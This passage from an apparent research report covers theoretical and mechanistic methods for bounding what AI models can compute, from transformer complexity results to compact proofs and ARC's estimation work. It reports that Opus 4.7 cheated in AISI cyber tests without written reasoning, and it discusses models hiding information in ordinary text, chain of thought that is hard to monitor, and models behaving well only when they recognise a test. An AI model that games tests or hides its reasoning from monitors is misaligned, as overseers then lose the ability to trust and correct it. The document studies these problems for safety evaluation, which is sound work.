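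With the same head sizes and 16-bit precision, Hdp is 4 × 256 × 16 = 16,384, or 2¹⁴. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2³⁵⁸⁴ tokens, a number with 1,079 digits. For 26 layers, the required length is 2 to the power of 14 × 2¹⁰⁴. No prompt will ever be that long, so the theorem doesn't limit any model that anyone will use. It matters to theorists because it shows that depth can be worth exponentially more than width. Chen and colleagues also show that one more layer is enough for a small model to do the task, and that a one-layer model can do it by writing down L intermediate results.

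### What writing adds

When a model reads back a token it has written, the output of its last layer becomes input to its first, and the computation can continue for as long as the model keeps writing. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that this falls outside their theorem. A later paper of theirs, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), measures how much it adds. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing t tokens before the answer, and TIME(t) the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

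TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half holds because a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine for each token it writes. This requires some idealisations, such as attention being divided evenly among the best-matching positions. The right half, which doesn't need these idealisations, means that a model can't do much more work than it has tokens for.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
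|---|---|
| About log n | At most problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P |

In the first row, the extra tokens may not expand what the model can compute. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a later result that a logarithmic number of steps leaves the model within TC⁰. In the last row, the earlier limits on linear equations no longer apply, although generating that many tokens may be too expensive.

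Researchers know less about the minimum number of steps for particular problems. Peng and colleagues prove that a one-layer model composing a long enough chain of functions must write a number of tokens that grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)). Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, study models whose heads each read from a single position instead of averaging over many. *Reasoning about Reasoning* summarises the known bounds for such models, which need a number of steps proportional to the input length for multiplication, finding a median, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even or odd).

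Parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so the 2022 theorem leaves open whether transformers can do them in one pass. But Amiri and colleagues point to experiments in which transformers needed written steps for both. For these problems, the TC⁰ upper bound was well above what the trained models achieved in one pass.

A proved minimum number of steps could also serve as one of AISI's minimum informative budgets, below which a failure is not evidence about what the model can do. AISI instead uses measured token counts, which are available for many more tasks than proofs are.

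### A prompt can contain the program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, construct a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt and no limit on how much it writes. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two memory tapes. The transformer executes the program one instruction at a time and records each step, and it uses this record to work out the current contents of the tapes. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes the transformer at most about t log t tokens.

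This transformer's weights contain only the numbers 0, ½, 1, 2 and 3. They encode no knowledge of chemistry or programming, and everything specific to the task is in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues built the transformer by hand and acknowledge that training might never produce such a model. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic, an idealised form of attention and an unlimited context window (the amount of text the model can process at once).

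Other work removes some of these assumptions. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that transformers with a fixed number of bits have the same universality, and that the context window has to grow with the memory a task needs rather than with its running time. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found a single system prompt that made an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a universal computing system. The model always chose its most likely token, and a modified decoding procedure added each output to the end of the text, so the text could outgrow the context window.

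So if E contains every possible prompt and allows unlimited writing, no theorem can establish a useful ceiling for such a model, because for any computable function, some prompt will get the model to compute it. This is less alarming than it sounds; whoever writes that prompt must already have a program that does the task, and could run it much faster on a laptop. A useful ceiling therefore has to limit what the prompt may contain, for example by allowing only prompts from people who can't do the task themselves. That limit depends on what people know, which theorems about transformers don't cover.

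### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

A more practical use of the theory is to estimate how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which matters to developers who monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. Strictly, it is the smallest such length over all reasonably sized circuits that compute the same function as the model. Nobody knows how to find this minimum, but any of these circuits gives an upper bound on it.

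To calculate the bound, the researchers break the network into operations on at most two numbers and count how many must happen in sequence. Adding 1,024 numbers, for example, takes ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. For Gemma 3 1B at its maximum input length, reading in the tokens takes 19 steps. The 22 layers with a short attention window take 169 steps each, the four with a full window take 181 each, and producing the output takes 29. The total is

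19 + 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 29 = 4,490

For the largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, the count comes to 11,662. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that automates the count, although its bounds are about 28 percent higher than those they calculated by hand.

Changing the architecture can greatly raise the depth. Some researchers have proposed models that reason in a "latent" chain of thought, feeding their internal activations back into the first layer instead of writing tokens. A thousand such steps in a model like Gemma 3 1B would raise the bound to about 4.5 million. If a model can also store activations in permanent memory and read them later, the architecture alone doesn't limit the depth.

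What counts as readable is a matter of judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training begins. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text or other media that people understand, and if nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning or trained the model to treat its tokens as a code for its activations. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and an input of S tokens, they estimate the depth as roughly

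L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, whereas doubling the width adds only four steps per layer. Depth has therefore grown slowly even as models have become much larger. No open-source model that reasons in writing exceeds 17,000.

Developers of closed models don't publish the figures needed for this formula. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but they consider greater depth a plausible contributor.

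Low depth doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is honest or even legible. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the depth unchanged even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer could in principle hide information in normal-looking text. Bad behaviour also doesn't always require long reasoning. When Opus 4.7 cheated in AISI's cyber tests, it usually wrote no reasoning.

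Turning a depth of 4,490 into a ceiling on capability also requires proving that some task needs more than 4,490 sequential steps. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve certain planning problems once they are large enough, but this too is a claim about what happens as inputs grow. Peng and colleagues describe proofs of this general type as "rare and hard to come by".

### Which tasks a proved ceiling can exclude

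A theorem that a transformer can't solve a problem usually means that the transformer can't get every instance right. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their negative results concern exact solutions, though some extend to approximate ones. A model could fail at satisfiability in this sense and still solve 99 percent of the formulas it is given. For a safety decision, a ceiling just below 100 percent is almost useless. The composition bound is better because it limits the average score, but it applies only to one-layer transformers.

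Tools weaken the limits further. A model with a code runner can write a short program that finds a path through a network, and the computer that runs it does the sequential work. The theorems remain true of the transformer, but the evaluator needs an upper bound on what the transformer and the computer can do together.

Many dangerous tasks also have no mathematical definition that a theorem could apply to. Finding a flaw in a company's software or helping a novice grow a pathogen isn't a family of problems indexed by an input length n. Someone could try to show that such work contains a hard problem, such as planning many steps ahead, but they would also have to show that real cases are large enough for the limit to matter and that no shortcut avoids the hard problem.

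The theorems are most useful when the developer controls how the model answers. If a model may output only a single token, with no written reasoning and no tools, then the TC⁰ limit applies to it however it was trained. A developer could use this to argue that the model can't carry out long sequential computations on large inputs. Few developers would want to sell a model this restricted, but they might use one as a component of a larger system.

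Even there, the ceiling would be loose for most models, because a theorem about all possible weights bounds the best model anyone could build with that architecture. It gives the same ceiling for a well-trained model as for one with random weights. A tighter ceiling for a particular model has to use that model's actual weights.

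## Proving performance bounds from circuits in small models

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a circuit in some very small models and used it, along with the trained weights, to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Their method also shows what proving an upper bound would require.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

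The task is to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough that the researchers could run them all and compare each proved bound with the true accuracy. They trained 151 transformers with one layer, one attention head and no feedforward network. Each started from a different random point and was trained on less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. On average, the models answer 99.92 percent of all inputs correctly.

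The model scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues split this calculation into three parts. The first is a set of weights that determines how much attention the head gives to each of the four numbers. The second is a set of weights that determines how a number that gets attention changes the scores. The third, the direct path, connects the last number to the output without going through the head.

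The model finds the largest number by attending to it more than to the others and copying it to the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 12, 40, 39 and 5, then 40 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest. Attending to a number mainly raises that number's own score, so the head in effect copies it. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of inputs. The order of the numbers and the direct path make very little difference.

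### From a circuit to a proof

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain calculation C, carried out on the weights of any model M with this architecture, gives a number no higher than the model's accuracy:

C(M) ≤ accuracy(M)

The researchers then run the calculation on a particular model. The record of this calculation makes up most of the proof, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

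The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. Suppose 40 is the largest number, and the model answers correctly when the smaller numbers are all 3s and when they are all 17s. Gross and colleagues prove that it must then answer correctly for a mixture of 3s and 17s, because averaging can't make the mixture more harmful than the worse of the two. They therefore need to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They also assume the least favourable order, which weakens the bound only slightly because order hardly matters to these models. This leaves fewer than 200,000 cases. They call the proof cubic because the number of cases grows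 with the cube of the number of possible answers.

To get below cubic length, a proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues do this by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming that the most harmful member is always present. This should work because the circuit gives small numbers little attention whatever the last number is. They tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows some of them, with accuracies averaged over the 151 models.

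| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on errors in the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof in the table guarantees only about 57 correct answers across the 16.8 million inputs, even though the model gets nearly all of them right.

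Brute force soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Checking a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4 percent. In this case, understanding the circuit gave a guarantee covering every possible input, which no feasible amount of testing could have provided.

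### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

To test their circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced the rest of the model's activity with averages. Gross and colleagues say their proofs instead use pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whichever possible values lower the score most. The real values are among the possible ones, so if the model still answers correctly under pessimal ablation, it also answers correctly when run normally.

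*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly requires the calculation to return a valid bound whatever explanation the researcher supplies, which makes a mistaken explanation much less dangerous. A poor explanation leaves more of the model unexplained, so pessimal ablation does more damage and the certified accuracy falls, possibly to zero, but it never rises above the true accuracy. An incomplete circuit can therefore still support a valid bound, whereas a high faithfulness score does not guarantee one.

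In one type of proof, Gross and colleagues replace the attention weights with a simple pattern in which attention depends only on a number's size. The more closely a model fits that pattern, the higher the accuracy they can certify. Across different types of proof, however, those that rely more on an explanation of how the model works are shorter but usually give looser bounds, unless the explanation is exact. A simple explanation leaves out small deviations, and the proof has to allow for their worst possible effect.

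### How small errors compound

A bound may be loose because the proof assumes several worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the model contributes y to the score, another contributes −y, and y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. A proof that bounds the parts separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, which gives a lower bound of −10 on the total.

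Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before bounding them. In the invented case, this moves −y into the first part, where it cancels exactly. In their models, the correction raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof certifies from 34.9 to 70.2 percent. The correction requires knowing which variable the two parts share, so it can't help with errors that have no known structure.

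The attention weights contain such errors. To calculate how much attention each number gets, the model in effect multiplies four matrices. Each matrix consists of a simple pattern that the researchers understand and a remainder that looks like noise. For one model, they calculated how much the product of the four remainders could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores, and the answer depended heavily on the method they used.

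| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look at every entry | under 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices, then bound how much the product can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| Bound the stretch of each matrix, then multiply the four bounds | 43 |
| Bound each matrix by the overall size of its entries, then multiply | 2,732 |

On the same scale, the attention scores of neighbouring numbers, such as 39 and 40, differ by about 7 in a typical model. The actual error is about a quarter of that, so it rarely matters. With a bound of 43, the proof can't rule out that 34 gets more attention than 40. A bound of 2,732 is several times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63, so the proof can't show which number gets the most attention.

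The bounds grow because each matrix stretches some directions much more than others. In the real model, the directions that one matrix stretches most rarely line up with those that the next one stretches most. A proof that examines the matrices separately has to assume that they always line up. Multiplying the matrices would show how well they actually line up, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. A more careful method lowered the bound to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices, but this is still about three times the actual error.

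This is a serious obstacle for deeper models. If each step loosens the bound by a factor of 1.5, the bound is about 58 times too large after ten steps and over 600 million times too large after fifty. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. When a worst-case proof is infeasible, they suggest estimating the typical case instead.

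### What a ceiling would need

Gross and colleagues expect upper bounds on accuracy to be straightforward to prove. Most of their theorems already bound the scores from both sides, and they think most of the others would only need minima and maxima swapped. They don't carry this out, and their models would be a poor test because an upper bound for a model with 99.92 percent accuracy can only lie between that figure and 100 percent. A useful test would need a model that fails at the task.

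Best-case ablation follows from their method, although it is not in their paper. It sets the unexplained parts to whichever possible values raise the score most. The real values are again among the possible ones, so the model can't score higher than this.

Take one input x. Let m(x) be the amount by which the explained part of the model favours some wrong answer over the right one, and let ε₁, …, εₙ be the most that each unexplained part can shift the comparison. The model is certain to answer x incorrectly if

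m(x) > ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The ceiling on accuracy is then 100 percent minus the share of inputs that meet this condition. The shifts correspond to the remainder r in the earlier formula C(E) ≤ max g(e) + max r(e). The researcher has to derive each ε from the weights, because the largest shift in a sample of inputs may not be the largest possible.

Suppose the explained part favours a wrong answer by 2 units and each unexplained part can shift the result by 0.5. Three such parts can shift it by at most 1.5, so the answer is still wrong and the input counts towards the ceiling. Four could produce a tie. Five could shift it by 2.5 and make the right answer win, so the proof can no longer show that the model gets this input wrong. If each of the five shifts were equally likely to help or hurt the right answer, independently of the others, all five would help in only one case in 32, but a proof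 can't rely on independence without establishing it.

The same reasoning gives a floor and a ceiling for a whole test. On a test of 100 inputs, for example, the explained part might favour the right answer by 2 units on 30 inputs and by 1 unit on 10. It might favour a wrong answer by 1 unit on 20 and by 2 units on the remaining 40.

| Unexplained parts | Largest total shift | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
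| 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0% | 100% |

With one unexplained part, the proof determines the accuracy exactly, but with five it shows only that the accuracy is between 0 and 100 percent, though it is still valid. The model's behaviour could be the same in both cases, because the five parts may contribute almost nothing.

Best-case ablation is likely to work worst on a model that is guessing. Such a model may give many answers nearly equal scores, so a small shift is enough to put the right one first. The ablation also uses the right answer to choose the most helpful values for the unexplained parts, separately for each input. A model that guesses among 64 answers is right about 1.6 percent of the time, but if no answer ever leads by more than the unexplained parts could shift it, the upper bound on its accuracy is 100 percent. To lower that bound, a researcher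 would have to show that the unexplained parts carry no information about the right answer, which is a stronger claim than that their effects are small.

Best-case ablation would work better on a model that is consistently wrong for a reason researchers understand. For example, if a model always copied the first of the four numbers and scored it far above the others, a proof could show that the model fails whenever a later number is larger. To prove a ceiling on performance, researchers need to explain why a model fails, but they usually look for the circuits behind its successes.

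This kind of ceiling would apply to every permitted input but only to one set of weights. The general argument holds for all weights, so a developer could rerun the calculation on a fine-tuned copy of the model. The developer couldn't do this for a stolen copy that a thief had modified, because it wouldn't have the new weights. If E includes fine-tuning, the proof also has to bound how training could change the weights, and the circuit in the original model doesn't determine that.

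### Adding numbers and combining permutations

Unlike large language models, the models that find the largest number have no feedforward network. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that do have one. These models add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, like a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that the models represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had established what the feedforward network does only by running it on every input, without explaining how it works.

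Yip and colleagues found that the network approximates an integral. Each of its 512 neurons contributes roughly one rectangle to the area under a curve. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, so that answer gets the highest score.

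A finite number of rectangles only approximates the area. To bound the error, Yip and colleagues assumed that the curve rises or falls at its steepest possible rate between the points where the neurons sample it. This calculation doesn't run the network on each input, and the time it takes grows with the number of neurons. In the main model, the bound was 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, whereas the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. Part of the gap arises because the rectangles cover too much area in some places and too little in others. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no quick way to calculate by how much.

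The result bounds the error of the feedforward network's approximation, not the accuracy of the whole model. The bound is still informative, because an error bound of 100 percent or more would be compatible with the network not computing the integral at all. The explanation also held for many other training runs, with 100 of 151 models having the expected matching frequencies in all their neurons.

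Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network has to learn the result of 14,400 ordered pairs. Two earlier teams had explained how such networks work, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that their explanations were inconsistent with each other. Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both teams had missed, then tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs.

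Their proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. With this method, the researchers proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks, and the proof ran three times as fast as brute force. Using only the earlier explanations, they couldn't obtain any useful bound with less computation than brute force.

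The same comparison could in principle certify failures, by finding pairs where a wrong answer leads in the idealised network by more than the possible difference. So far, though, it has mainly been used to judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare several ways of explaining neural networks and consider compact proofs promising because they take into account many qualities of a good explanation. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper on permutations, so this endorsement is not independent.

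### Circuits with guarantees in image models

In the work on small transformers, researchers first found a circuit and then tried to use it in a proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) builds the proof into the search for the circuit, using small image models that include ones for recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs.

A standard circuit search starts with the whole model and removes components one at a time, as long as the output on sample images stays close to the original. Hadad and colleagues remove a component only if verification software can prove that the output stays within a set tolerance of the original for every image in a small region around the samples. They join the model and the candidate circuit into one network with a shared input, and the software searches the region for any input that makes the two outputs differ by more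 than the tolerance.

The standard search produced circuits that met this requirement in only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The new search produced circuits that always met it and were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they contained 19.2 components on average instead of 16.5. But the proofs made the new search slow. It took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the standard method.

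When researchers ablate the components outside a circuit, they usually set them to zero or to their average values. Hadad and colleagues also use software to prove that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every value those components could take as the input varies over a region. Circuits found with zero or average values met this standard in only 33 to 63 percent of cases, so a circuit can look faithful under one replacement value and fail under another that the model could produce.

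Under this guarantee, if the tolerance is δ, the unexplained part of the model can raise or lower the output by at most δ. That would supply the remainder term in a ceiling, but a ceiling also requires a bound on what the circuit itself can do, and the guarantee must cover every relevant input. Hadad and colleagues prove agreement between circuit and model only near chosen images, whereas an attacker can give a language model prompts that aren't close to any of the developer's examples.

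Hadad and colleagues say that verification software is improving quickly but is still limited for state-of-the-art models. Gross and colleagues also leave open whether proofs based on circuits can scale to larger models. They think this depends largely on whether interpretability can scale, because a proof has to use worst-case assumptions for any part of the model that nobody can explain in detail.

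## Estimating behaviour from a model's internal structure without proof

A worst-case proof has to assume that all the unexplained parts of a model push the answer in the same direction, even though their effects may mostly cancel. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that does theoretical research on AI alignment, describes a way to do without this assumption. Its researchers treat the parts as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and then calculate what the model will do on average. The result is a best estimate, so it can be too high or too low. (People often call the centre ARC, but it is a different organisation from ARC Prize.)

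### Presuming independence

Suppose a program C reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic. Someone who studies C finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Someone who studies the model finds that the conditions are independent, and that each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophic output is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

An evaluator who only sampled the model would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one such output. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in all. (A million runs would show each condition only once on average, so a precise estimate would take several times as many.)

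Nearly all of this saving comes from independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. A worst-case proof that used only the three separate rates would have to allow for this, so it couldn't establish an upper bound below one in a million.

The centre also gives an example where presuming independence gives the wrong answer. A small logic circuit outputs "true" if x₁ and x₂ are both true and x₂ and x₃ are both true. If each input is true half the time, each pair is true a quarter of the time, and presuming that the pairs are independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because x₂ belongs to both pairs. An estimator can correct the error if it is given the information that the pairs share an input.

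The same mistake causes a much larger error when the events are rare. If each input is true one time in a thousand, the naive estimate is 10⁻¹² and the right answer is 10⁻⁹, so the estimate is a thousand times too low. Without a proof, an explanation that misses something can make a dangerous behaviour look far rarer than it is, whereas in the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues a poor explanation could only weaken a bound.

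The Alignment Research Center calls an estimate mechanistic if someone deduces it from the model's structure instead of generalising from a sample of its behaviour. The term has no formal definition. In the centre's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers, speaking for himself, offers a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

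This rule has strange consequences. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a model outputs 0 on average, but the model then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for n = 20, because it has no structural basis for extending the result to the other inputs. If the model really does always output 1, the centre believes that a short explanation of this must exist, but the estimator can't give 1 until someone supplies that explanation. The rule makes more sense for a model that might be behaving well only because it recognises a test, since a hundred good outputs from such a model are weak evidence about the next one.

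A mechanistic estimator can presume independence without proving it. The 2026 post uses the example of estimating what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. The estimator can start from one half and treat the numbers as uncorrelated, so that checking one gives no information about the others. Mathematicians have proved that the fraction tends to one half, but they haven't proved the lack of correlation. The centre relies on a broader conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever a computation does something that a simple argument makes very unlikely, there is a structural reason for it.

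### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is hard to match as a way to estimate an average, because a large random sample is nearly always representative. The centre's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well with about the same computation.

To state it, let θ be the parameters of a model M, and let π be an explanation of their structure that is at most a constant multiple of θ in length. The model takes a context c and a further input x. An estimator G receives θ, π, c and a tolerance ε, and may run for about as long as it takes to run the model 1/ε² times. The principle says that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for every ε

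mean_c [(G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean_x M(c, x))²] ≤ ε² × mean_c [var_x M(c, x)]

where mean_c and mean_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and var_x is the variance over inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have, on average, with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, sampling gets 10,000 runs. For a model that answers "yes" half the time, its typical error is then half a percentage point, and G has to be at least that accurate.

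The context c is there to keep π from simply containing the answer, as it could in the centre's first version of the principle, which had no c. With a random c, the estimator has to answer many different questions about the same model, and π is too short to list all the answers.

The explanation is meant for an algorithm to use, so it could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. Most interpretability research instead looks for a partial account that a person can follow.

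A logic circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why the principle might be true. Suppose it outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, when a simple argument would lead us to expect 50 percent. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which π can record. Another is that only the first ten bits matter and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case π identifies those bits, and the estimator runs all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer. If it had time for only 512, it would run those and count half of the rest as giving 1, which is slightly better than sampling. The centre hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure.

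A suitable explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In a "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm follows the model's training and builds π alongside it, using a comparable amount of compute. The 2026 post gives a reason for following the training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a model's weights in this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights might therefore be unable to make the estimate.

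### Explaining networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for attempts to understand a network completely. The centre counts something as an explanation of a network only if it yields a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance. One of its two ways of judging the estimate is to compare its mean squared error with that of sampling, using the same amount of computation for both.

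The other, surprise accounting, measures how much the estimate leaves unexplained. An outcome with probability 2⁻ᵏ has k bits of surprise. The researcher adds up the surprise of every check the explanation relies on and any surprise that remains after comparing the estimate with the real accuracy. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network's weights, so a long list of unexplained coincidences fails this test even if it leads to the right number.

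The centre spent most of its time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Best explanation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial; no estimate that matches sampling |

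With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is just the smaller one. The 10-parameter network gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network answers correctly if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the point (x₀, x₁) falls in. In four of these regions, the answer is always right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one, and it is. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients have to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore goes wrong only in a thin sliver next to the line. The sliver contains about one input in 2π × 2¹¹, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This took a handful of operations, whereas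 sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four of them contributes 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions contributes 4, and finding two near-equalities contributes 11 each. The centre thinks training plausibly had to supply about this much optimisation, mainly to make the coefficients nearly equal, so it considers the network fully understood.

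Checking the regions one by one soon becomes impractical as networks get deeper, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They produced two estimates that need different amounts of computation, but are less sure that this amounts to a full understanding.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and the researchers worked out what five of them do. One approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one. Others store the largest number with one of the earlier numbers left out, which helps find the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build their own network, which has 22 hidden neurons and is 99 percent accurate, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in theirs. The other 11 neurons in the trained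 network have denser connections, and the small errors in the description of the first five matter more as the analysis goes on.

So the researchers could recognise several features of the network, and even improve on its design, without being able to calculate how often it is right. Sampling estimates this easily, since testing the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate that is as accurate for the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests testing each method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. The centre would regard success as a major breakthrough. None of the posts it has since listed on its blog includes a solution.

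### Wide networks with random weights

The centre's clearest success so far is with much larger, untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks) with random weights. Its method estimates a particular network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it.

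The method, cumulant propagation, tracks summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' average activations, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher orders describe how the activations depart from a bell curve. The inputs follow a bell curve, so their cumulants are known, and a simple rule gives the effect of multiplying by a layer's weights. The next step, which in these networks usually replaces negative values with zero, needs an approximation. For example, if a neuron's value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after this step is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The algorithm repeats this layer by layer and ignores cumulants above a chosen order.

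Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth and large width n, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experiments with other functions gave similar results. In networks 256 neurons wide, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

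The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. The researchers changed the final step so that a neuron's output was 1 if its value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of exceeding 3. They allowed about as much computation for each estimate as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The method's relative error was under 30 percent even for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million.

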